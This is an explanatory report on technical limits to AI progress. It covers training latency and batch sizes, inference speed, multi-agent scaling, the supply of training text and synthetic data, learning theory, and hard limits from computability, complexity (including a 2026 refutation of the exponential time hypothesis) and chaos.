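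*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), by contrast, found that the critical batch size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off during training, with a similar pattern in models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. If the level does not rise in longer runs, batches cannot keep growing. Starting with small batches and enlarging them still cut the number of training steps for the smaller model by 43%, with slightly better results. If that saving held at the frontier, it would allow a run about three times bigger.

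Developers could also build shallower, wider models, since chips can share the work within a layer but have to process the layers in order. Keeping the number of layers constant while batches grew would push the latency wall out by many orders of magnitude. Epoch AI considers this less likely than larger batches. Researchers have published little on how much it would reduce a model's performance.

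### What has changed since 2024

Nvidia has enlarged the groups of chips that share fast links from eight to 72. In the simulation, fast links among all chips raised the figure to 20 times the baseline, so groups of 72 should provide part of that gain. Memory speed has barely kept pace with arithmetic speed. According to the specifications in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the newer GB200 can do about 625 operations on 4-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one from memory, which is close to the H100's ratio for 8-bit numbers.

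Companies also want to train across several sites, where the volume of data is more of a problem than the distance. A signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in 5 milliseconds, while each step in a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take about 0.8 seconds under the baseline assumptions. But if two sites each process half of every batch, each has to receive gradients for some 13 trillion weights at every step, which requires a connection of about 260 terabits per second at 16 bits per weight. If the sites exchange updates only once every 100 steps, 2.6 terabits per second is enough, but the two copies' weights diverge between exchanges and the model may learn less from the same text.

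Data movement restricts total compute far less in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks, than in ordinary training. Each attempt needs only enough chips to run one copy of the model, and the copies do not have to communicate while they work. They occasionally need updated weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight. The finished attempts are mostly text and take up very little space.

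Such a run also has a sequential limit, because a model writes one token after another. At 35 tokens a second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 48 minutes. If every weight update waits for attempts of that length, three months allows only about 2,700 updates. Developers can avoid much of the waiting by starting new attempts early, but then the model learns partly from attempts by an outdated version of itself.

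### The speed of a single model

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, usually determines how fast a model generates text, because the chips have to read the weights again for every new token. Epoch AI calculated how long this takes for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so each reading takes 0.87 milliseconds. The arithmetic for a single user takes far less time.

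When a system serves many users at once, it can read the weights once to produce a token for each of them. In Epoch AI's example, the rack's total output rises with the number of users up to about 870, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

Real systems are slower. After fitting the calculation to 111 test runs, Epoch AI estimated that chips achieve about 30% of their rated memory bandwidth and lose another 5 milliseconds per token to communication and other overheads. One token would then take about 8 milliseconds, a speed of some 125 tokens a second. More than half of that time goes on the overheads, so faster memory alone would not double the speed. (A small "draft" model that guesses several tokens ahead, for the large model to check together, can raise output about threefold while memory is the bottleneck.)

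Epoch AI has also estimated that, in models that use all their weights on every token, speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters and rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth. So a model 100 times larger would be ten times slower, and ten times the bandwidth would only about double its speed.

Because of these effects, FLOP/s is a poor guide to how useful a chip is for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Nvidia's GB300 scores about 25 times as high as an H100 on this index for work by AI agents, although it has only 2.5 times the FLOP/s. Linking chips in groups of 72 instead of eight accounts for a factor of about 1.9. Li found in *AI inference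 capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for this kind of work across all chips grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Most of this growth allows more copies of a model to run, rather than making one copy run faster. In tests reported by Nexithon Technologies, a rack of Nvidia's newest chips gave each user 161 tokens a second when handling five requests at once. With 1,536 requests, total output was 61 times higher, but each user received only 32 tokens a second and often waited several seconds for the first. A 100,000-token chain of reasoning would take about 10 minutes with five requests and 52 minutes with 1,536. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that OpenAI and other companies are evaluating specialized chips from Cerebras and Groq for tasks where speed matters more than total output.

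### Groups of agents

If a company cannot make one model much faster, it can set many models to work on the same problem. Genewein and colleagues list large groups of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence. They calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year for a decade, then for every AI instance that can run today, it could be possible to run more instances than there are people.

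The easiest way to use many agents is to have each one try the whole problem on its own. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 attempts and 99% with 500. This assumes that the attempts fail independently and that someone can recognise the right answer. Both assumptions are easier to meet in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, than in business strategy.

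Agents that divide a problem face the same difficulty as chips that divide a training run. Under Amdahl's law, if a share s of the work has to happen in order, n workers can speed it up by at most a factor of 1/(s + (1 − s)/n). When 5% of the work is sequential, 100 agents are at most 17 times as fast as one, and 10,000 are at most 20 times as fast.

About 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science (September 2026). That is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent. Thousands of agents can clearly contribute to one result, but we cannot tell from one success whether 1,000 agents would have needed ten times as long or hardly any longer.

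Communication adds overhead that Amdahl's law leaves out. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents form almost 500,000. If every agent reads a 1,000-token report from each of the others, a group of 129 is enough to fill each agent's 128,000-token memory. Managers and summaries reduce the reading, as they do in human organisations, but they also lose detail and add delays.

Reading also takes computing power. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025, all of the world's latest Nvidia chips together could write 20 billion tokens per second if the model read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it wrote, and 500 million if it read 128,000. Agents that have to read a large amount of one another's work could therefore produce 40 times less on the same hardware.

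Much of that reading is repeated, and better storage can avoid the repetition. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, in which eight chips served 512 coding sessions for eight hours. Without shared storage, 60% of the reading work was spent on text the system had already processed. Keeping the results in shared storage raised output 3.7-fold. The companies stand to gain from that result, and the sessions were not working together on one problem, but agents that share documents would have the same kind of repetition to avoid.

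## Will AI run out of data to learn from?

The largest training run that chip delays allow would read 7.2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, more than twice the amount of text on the internet. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the internet holds about 3.1 × 10¹⁵ tokens of text, including text that search engines cannot reach. Developers will therefore run short of text long before they reach the latency wall, unless they find other data or learn to train models with less.

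### Why more compute calls for more text

A language model's loss is a measure of how wrong its predictions of the next token are. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as models grow and read more. The best known is the Chinchilla law, named after a 2022 model from DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and researchers fit the constants to experiments. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Enlarging the model shrinks only the second term. With a fixed amount of text, the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β, however many chips the developer buys.

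Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The usual rule, from the Chinchilla experiments, is 20 tokens per parameter. For a compute budget C, this gives D = √(20C/6), so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. Under this rule, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4, would train a model with 9 trillion parameters on about 180 trillion tokens.

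A model can still learn from its second hundred trillion tokens. The usual explanation, given by a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, is that the world contains a huge number of rare things. Some come up only once in a hundred billion tokens, and a model needs several examples to learn them.

### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the public web from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

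They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Filtering experiments suggested that only 10% to 40% of web text is worth using. But a model can train on good text more than once, which they counted as multiplying the supply by three to five. The result was an effective stock of 300 to 400 trillion tokens. The run of 10²⁸ FLOP would use roughly half of it.

The stock of text grows by at most about 10% a year, while the largest training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that training sets would match the stock in size between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, in a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers often train a smaller model on extra text because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If they used five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, training sets would match the stock a year earlier.

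As of late 2026, the forecast period has begun, but the largest known run is still only 1% of that size. If runs grow fivefold a year, they will reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2029. Most known training sets are also well below the stock. Epoch AI lists 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, a Chinese model from April 2025, and 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The second figure is close to the whole supply of good web text, so if it is correct, it probably includes repeated or synthetic text.

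Training compute is also less closely tied to the amount of text than it used to be. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often use synthetic tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to take at least as much compute as the initial training on text.

Text in some languages will run out much earlier. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). That would be about 7 trillion tokens before filtering, less than half of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

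### Sparse models want more

Many recent models are sparse, meaning that each token passes through only a few of the model's experts. This saves arithmetic, but each weight then sees only a fraction of the text, which is probably why sparse models need more of it. *Slowdown After 2028* cites measurements from January 2025 in which a model that used one weight in eight did best with about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model. With one weight in 32, the factor was about six. Meta had also found that 40 tokens per parameter suited Llama 3.1 better than 20. Together, these figures give the following needs:

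| Model | Best number of tokens per active parameter | Tokens wanted at 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Chinchilla rule | 20 | 180 trillion |
| Ordinary, Llama 3.1 rule | 40 | 260 trillion |
| One weight in 8 active | 120 | 450 trillion |
| One weight in 32 active | 240 | 630 trillion |

For the most efficient training, the two sparse models would need more text than the effective stock. The sparsest would exhaust it in a run of 2 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only four to eight times the size of Grok 4's. A developer with less text can still train a larger model on it, but less efficiently.

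### Getting more from the same text

In 2023 experiments, training a model on the same text up to four times worked nearly as well as training it on new text, but the benefit of further repetition shrank quickly, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026).

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. With the usual methods, too many passes through the data or too many parameters made the models worse, because they memorised their text instead of learning general patterns. The researchers made weight decay 30 times stronger than usual. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the combination would need about a fifth as much data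 to match the standard method. A small model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so the finished system need not take much computation to run.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding random words in the model's input during training was worth another 1.3 times as much text. It also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones. The Chinchilla law treats model size and data as separate terms, so it leaves out this effect and probably understates the problem for the largest models. Both studies used less than a ten-thousandth of the text that went into Qwen3, and nobody has published a test of these savings at full scale.

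Another option is to add explanations to the text. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025), one model trained on 10 billion tokens of documents four times, while another trained once on the same documents with model-written reasoning added. The first model's scores levelled off, while the second's kept rising, especially in mathematics. The added reasoning may have passed on knowledge from the larger dataset used to train the model that wrote it, so the comparison may overstate how much a model can learn from the documents alone.

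### Pictures, video and private text

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second, they would add about 400 trillion tokens. Audio would add at most 100 trillion. Allowing for repetition and for growth until 2030, Epoch put the total for all media at between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens. The range is so wide partly because nobody knows how few tokens are enough to represent an image. It is also unclear how much training on photographs would improve a model's reasoning about law or chemistry.

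Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens of text. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also gravely violate privacy, and no single company has access to all the text.

They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The AI industry now spends more than that on chips, but text typed that fast would hardly be worth learning from.

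### Text written by models

Models can write far faster than people. OpenAI's systems were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The main worry about training on such text is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated this for several generations. The text deteriorated, and rare content disappeared first.

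A simplified example shows why. Suppose that each of many facts appears in one document out of a thousand, and that each generation of models is trained on a thousand documents written by the previous one. By chance, 37% of the facts will be missing from the first set of documents. The next model is not trained on those facts, so it cannot pass them on. After ten generations, about 84% of the facts will be lost, even if every model reproduces its training data perfectly.

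Collapse depends on throwing away the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it in every generation, quality fell much less. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that new text on the web joins the old text instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, they showed that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each dataset replaces the last. If the datasets accumulate, generation n supplies only 1/n of the data and adds 1/n² as much error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded.

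The web still contains a lot of human text, but its share is falling. *Model Collapse* (2026), a post on the AI-critical blog The AI Downside, reports a Pew Research Center finding that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship.

To improve by training on its own output, rather than just avoid collapse, a model needs something to pick out the good answers, because unselected output gives it no new information. This is often possible because checking an answer tends to be easier than finding it. For example, a developer can have a model write a hundred programs, run them all and keep those that work. Epoch AI estimated that a model reasoning step by step uses ten times as much compute per answer and writes about as well as a model with ten times the training compute. On that basis, producing synthetic data for the larger model would take about as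 much compute as training it, doubling the total. If the checks are unreliable, however, using more compute eventually stops improving the data.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on such tasks needs no human answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. It used its current skill to guide a search for better moves, then trained on the results, which made the next search better.

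In 2025, *Slowdown After 2028* questioned whether reinforcement learning could teach language models new abilities. It cited a study that compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better when they had only a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them when given enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test. Training seemed to make a model more reliable at what it could already do, without giving it new abilities.

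Results since then make that ceiling look much less restrictive, at least in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers among AI's achievements in 2026. No training text contained that proof, so a system limited to repeating human answers could not have produced it. The result does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed, since such projects also use enormous numbers of attempts.

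### How little data could be enough?

People learn from far less text than language models do. Someone who heard or read 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take in about a billion words by the age of 20. Qwen3's training set is nearly 30,000 times larger. *But won't we run out of data*, a page on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's website If Anyone Builds It, uses this sort of comparison to argue that a data shortage would delay AI only until someone invented better methods.

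One objection to this comparison is that people also learn from their senses. An eye sends the brain very roughly 10 million bits a second, or about 500 terabytes over the same 20 years, while 36 trillion tokens of text take up only about 140 terabytes. But most of what the eye sends is repetitive, and people who are born blind learn language and science too. However, evolution gave the brain a head start that an untrained model lacks. The comparison is good evidence that much better methods exist, but it doesn't help predict when anyone will find them.

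Learning theory gives firmer bounds. The sample complexity of a problem is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose a learner is looking for a rule that separates poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, and knows that the rule is one of H candidates. A candidate that is wrong about more than a share ε of mushrooms has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm), of fitting m random examples. The chance that any bad candidate fits them all is therefore below H × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

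m = (ln H + ln(1/δ))/ε

If the candidates are all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules that fit into 1,000 bits, about 70,000 examples give 99% accuracy with 99% confidence. A learner whose prior assumptions narrowed the candidates to 100-bit rules would need only about 7,400, so good assumptions can replace a lot of data.

Learning also requires a minimum amount of data. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so singling out one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely rules takes at least 1,000 answers. Likewise, in reinforcement learning, a model told only whether it succeeded gets at most one bit of feedback per attempt, even if the attempt is 100,000 tokens long.

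In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner. It considers every computer program that could be producing the data and gives a program of K bits a starting weight of 2^(−K), so that simpler explanations count for more. It predicts whatever the programs with the most total weight predict, then drops the programs that were wrong. Suppose a 1,000-bit program is producing a string of zeros and ones. Each time the learner makes a mistake, it drops programs that held at least half of the remaining weight, so the total at least halves. The true program always keeps its weight of 2^(−1000), so the learner can make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the string is.

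No method makes fewer errors on average across all computable worlds than Solomonoff's. Marcus Hutter's AIXI adds planning to it. Neither can run on a real computer, because both would need the output of every program, including those that run forever without producing one. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text roughly approximates Solomonoff's method, but nobody has measured how far today's models are from it.

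### Data that has to be measured

Even the ideal learner cannot work out a fact that its data do not determine. In mathematics, programming and games, people have written down the rules, so a computer can generate as many examples as the computing budget allows. But no amount of computing on existing text will reveal whether a new drug damages the liver, unless the text contains enough chemistry and biology to settle the question. Simulations help only as far as they are accurate, and their accuracy has to come from earlier measurements.

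A market for measured data is already growing. 姚 (2026) reports in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that Mecka AI recruits people to wear sensors while they make coffee or repair appliances, and sells the recordings to makers of humanoid robots. 姚 also describes how computation can make a small amount of measured data more useful. At a cancer centre in New York, experts wrote eight rules for sorting patient records and tested them on 3,200 hand-labelled records. The resulting model identified a type of cancer with 93% accuracy.

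### The abstraction barrier

Some researchers suspect a deeper problem with human text, that a model trained on it may never get beyond human concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Lerchner argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that only a being with experiences can connect symbols to the world and so form new basic concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it written before Newton, and think it very unlikely that it could arrive at general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation.

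The thought experiment is weaker than it looks, because a person with the same library could not have arrived at relativity either. The measurements that support it did not exist yet. A fairer test would be whether the model could get as far as Newton, who started from the books and observations of that time. Nobody has run such a test at the scale of a modern model.

Lerchner's philosophical argument is also mainly directed at a different claim, that machines can be conscious, according to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends the argument. A machine without experiences might still find a new concept that improves its predictions. In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019), Ried, Eva and colleagues built a very simple program that did something like this, inferring hidden properties of its surroundings and using them in new situations.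 The program worked in a toy world, so the result refutes only the claim that no machine can form abstractions at all.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) makes a milder claim that does not depend on consciousness. It argues that combining existing concepts is different from inventing new ones, and that open-ended intelligence requires both. The proofs of 2026 do not settle whether current models can invent concepts, since a new proof may need only old ones. Even if they cannot, Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of AI systems could still far exceed human abilities by being faster and more numerous. If the barrier is real, AI would probably have to learn from raw measurements to get past it, and progress would then depend partly on how quickly experiments can supply them.

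## Which problems stay hard however capable the solver?

Some problems stay hard even with better data and faster chips. Mathematicians have proved that no program can settle certain questions. Other problems have answers, but every known method of finding them could take longer than the age of the universe. Some forecasts fail because small measurement errors grow too fast, and some experiments take years to run. Some of these limits are firmer than others. In October 2026, AI systems overturned three limits on computation that experts had widely believed but never proved.

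### Questions that no program can settle

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem. Such a program would have to report correctly, in finite time, whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input.

The proof supposes that someone has written such a program, called Halts. A programmer could then write a second one, Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses Halts to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. Contrary then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary reads its own text, it stops only if Halts has reported that it runs forever, and it runs forever only if Halts has reported that it stops. Halts is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

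Kurt Gödel published two related theorems in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every proof. The first theorem, in a slightly stronger version from 1936, is that if a formal system includes basic arithmetic and never proves a contradiction, there is a statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that such a system cannot prove that it is free of contradictions. Because no computer can solve the halting problem, there is also no formal system that proves only true statements and can settle every claim about whether a program stops. If there were, a computer could solve the halting problem by working through all possible proofs until it reached the right one.

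The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see the truth of Gödel's unprovable statement, so human minds can do something no machine can. Critics usually reply that a person can be sure of the statement only by knowing that the system is free of contradictions, and nobody knows this about a system as complicated as a mind. If the reply is right, Gödel's theorems give people no advantage over AI.

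These theorems limit a machine that acts in the world less than people often suppose. No single method works for every program, but a machine can still settle particular cases and answer "don't know" for the rest. In 2024 an online group, many of them amateurs, determined which of the roughly 17 trillion Turing machines (very simple model computers) with five internal states eventually stop when started on a blank tape. Of those that stop, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps.

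Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to nearly any question about what programs do, such as whether they will ever delete a file. So even a superintelligence could not write a perfect checker for all software. But it could write its own programs to be easy to check, and refuse to run any others.

The halting problem also assumes unlimited memory. A program with 300 bits of memory has only 2³⁰⁰ possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without stopping, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. A computer could therefore always determine whether the program halts by running it for 2³⁰⁰ steps, if it had enough time.

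### A scheduling puzzle

Suppose a conference has 300 talks, and the organiser must put each one in the morning or the afternoon. Each of 1,200 participants submits three wishes, for example that talk 12 is in the morning, talk 85 in the afternoon and talk 240 in the morning. A participant is content if at least one wish comes true. Is there a schedule that makes everyone content?

Computer scientists call this puzzle 3-SAT. Checking a proposed schedule takes at most 3,600 look-ups, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible schedules, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit, would perform about 10⁷⁵ operations per second. Even if it could test one schedule per operation, trying them all would take 2 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or 65 million years. It would need less than two seconds for 250 talks, but 66 billion years for 310, almost five times the age of the universe.

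Such growth is exponential, because each extra talk doubles the work. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. With n³ steps, doubling the input's size multiplies the work by only eight. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as it can with the schedule. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P. This is the P versus NP question.

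3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. The puzzle becomes easy, and falls in P, if each participant has only two wishes instead of three. If the organiser refuses one wish, they must grant the other, so each decision forces a chain of others and the organiser soon finds out whether it leads to a contradiction.

Trying every schedule is also far from the best way to solve 3-SAT. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method whose running time grows as φⁿ, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. For 300 talks, φⁿ is about 5 × 10⁶². The Earth-mass computer would finish in a few billionths of a second instead of 65 million years, but Colossus 2 would still need more than 10³⁷ years. The time brute force takes is therefore a limit on brute force only, and calling a problem impossible on that basis also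 requires showing that no shortcut exists.

### Good answers to hard problems

All these running times are for the worst case. Vassilevska Williams and Williams told their MIT students in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (2024) that in practice SAT "is often solved very efficiently", but that some practical cases still take exponential time. Real problems usually have structure that a solver can use. For example, fixing one talk in a schedule may settle a dozen others, and when the solver reaches a dead end, it can record the cause and avoid every other schedule that contains the same conflict.

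An organiser who can accept a few unhappy participants has a much easier job. If a coin toss decides each talk, all three of a participant's wishes fail with probability 1/8, so on average 1,050 of the 1,200 participants are content. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than this 7/8 share for every set of wishes. But that too is a worst-case result, and good solvers usually do better on ordinary inputs.

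Working out which player can force a win in chess on an n × n board provably takes exponential time in the worst case, whether or not P equals NP. AlphaZero plays far better than any person without solving the positions it faces, because it only needs to find better moves than its opponent. Similarly, delivery routes and factory layouts can be good without being optimal, so calling such a planning task "NP-hard" (at least as hard as every problem in NP) is a poor argument that a superintelligence could not do it well.

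There are firm limits on approximation too. A host may want to divide guests between two rooms to separate as many pairs of rivals as possible. A method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division would. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that for a range of optimisation problems, this makes it NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than one of the field's main tools already does. The rivals problem is one of them, so no polynomial-time method can improve on the 87.8% guarantee unless P equals NP.

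Approximate solutions don't help break codes, because a key that is almost right is useless. Cryptographers also choose keys at random, which leaves attackers no structure to exploit. A 128-bit key has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If xAI's Colossus 2 data center could test one value per floating-point operation, trying them all would take about 7 billion years. Lance Fortnow argued in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people expected if P equalled NP, while codes remain unbroken.

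### The refuted hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables (the talks in the puzzle). ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, because a running time can grow faster than every polynomial but more slowly than 2^(cn).

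Researchers used ETH to derive many other limits, as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). For example, the obvious way to find k people who all know one another in a crowd of n is to check every group of k, which takes about n^k steps. If ETH were true, no method could be much faster.

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had independently found a 3-SAT algorithm that refutes it ten days earlier, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

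The new result is that for every ε above zero, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps, multiplied by a polynomial. For any proposed c, an algorithm with ε smaller than c therefore needs fewer steps than the hypothesis allows once n is large enough. The algorithms also count the solutions, which is generally harder than finding one.

There is no practical speed-up because the input has to be "large enough". OpenAI's bound on the exponent is a constant times n log log n/√(log n). With a constant of 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent for 300 talks is 318, so the bound is worse than trying all 2³⁰⁰ schedules. The exponent would fall to 0.1n only at about 2^20,000 talks, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked through the algorithm's actual settings and found that it tries every possibility for any input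 with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the participants' lists of wishes).

Simpler proofs soon followed. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. They said that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT was "invaluable" for exploring definitions and approaches (quoted in Cook 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*).

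The refutation does not extend to all of NP either. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through n cities. The best exact method for this takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. Any problem in NP can be translated into a 3-SAT puzzle, but the translation adds variables. If the translation turned n cities into n² variables, then with ε = 0.01 the new method would take 2^(0.01n²) steps, which is more than 2ⁿ for over 100 cities.

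Two other conjectured limits fell in the same month, as Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. APSP (all pairs shortest paths) asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network. The table gives the rate at which the number of steps grows:

| Problem | Conjectured minimum | Result in October 2026 |
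|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 2^(cn) for some c above zero | 2^(εn) for every ε above zero |
| 3SUM | about n² | n^1.9992 |
| APSP, with whole-number distances | about n³ | n^2.9995 |

The improvement for 3SUM is tiny. With a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n², and any overhead in the new algorithm could easily cancel that. Gasarch suggests replacing the old conjecture with a weaker one, that no method beats n^1.5, but jokes that an AI may then find an algorithm that takes n^1.499999 steps.

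Two years earlier, Gasarch had listed the reasons for believing all these conjectures. One was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. This turned out to be weak evidence, because people had missed algorithms that existed. For P ≠ NP, Gasarch also argued that a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The other three conjectures had no comparable support.

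P versus NP is still open. Proving that the two classes differ requires ruling out every polynomial-time algorithm, including ones that look nothing like a search. In June 2026 Fortnow wrote that the field did not have "a viable approach" to the question and could not even prove that SAT has no quadratic-time algorithm. A commenter objected that Turing had ruled out infinitely many programs with one short proof. Another replied that Turing's result covers programs with unlimited time, and that proving what programs cannot do within a time limit is much harder.

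Fortnow also predicted that neither people nor machines would settle P versus NP in his lifetime. He made that prediction four months before AI overturned ETH, so it is now less convincing, although finding an algorithm is a different task from proving that none exists. A forecast that AI will never be able to do something is well founded if it follows from the halting theorem. If it depends on P ≠ NP, it relies on a well-supported guess. If it depends on a more precise conjecture about running times, it deserves much less confidence than it would have in September 2026.

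### Chaos and the length of forecasts

Prediction can also fail when the computation is easy. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points lead to very different outcomes. An initial measurement error δ grows roughly as

error after time t = δ × e^(λt)

where λ is a constant of the system, called the Lyapunov exponent. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches Δ, it lasts for a time of ln(Δ/δ)/λ. Measuring ten times more precisely adds ln 10/λ, or about 2.3/λ, however good the instruments already are.

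In weather forecasts, errors in large patterns such as storms double roughly every two days, so λ is about 0.35 per day. If the initial error is 1% of the largest tolerable one, the forecast stays within tolerance for 13 days. Making every measurement ten times more accurate adds less than a week. Making them a million times more accurate would add 40 days, which is still too little to predict in January whether it will rain on a particular day in June.

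The formula is probably too generous, because small swirls of air change faster than storms. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies spread to larger ones, and that each step takes less time the smaller the eddies are. In a simple version, every halving of size shortens the step to 63% of the one above it. If the last step, up to the size of a storm, takes five days, then an error that starts in arbitrarily small eddies reaches the storm in

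5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 13.5 days

In this model, no improvement in measurement can extend the forecast beyond two weeks. The atmosphere's true limit is uncertain, since it depends on how energy is distributed among eddies of different sizes. Climate is easier to predict than weather in one respect, because chaos makes individual days unpredictable but not their averages. We can be confident, for example, that next July in Madrid will be warmer than next January.

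AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued in 2023 that chaos limits prediction even for a superintelligence. One of its examples was pinball. When a ball bounces off a round peg, a small error in its position becomes an error in its direction, and the uncertainty grows about fivefold with every bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to more than 2 centimetres after 12 bounces, enough to miss the next peg. Quantum uncertainty would soon stop better instruments from reducing the initial error.

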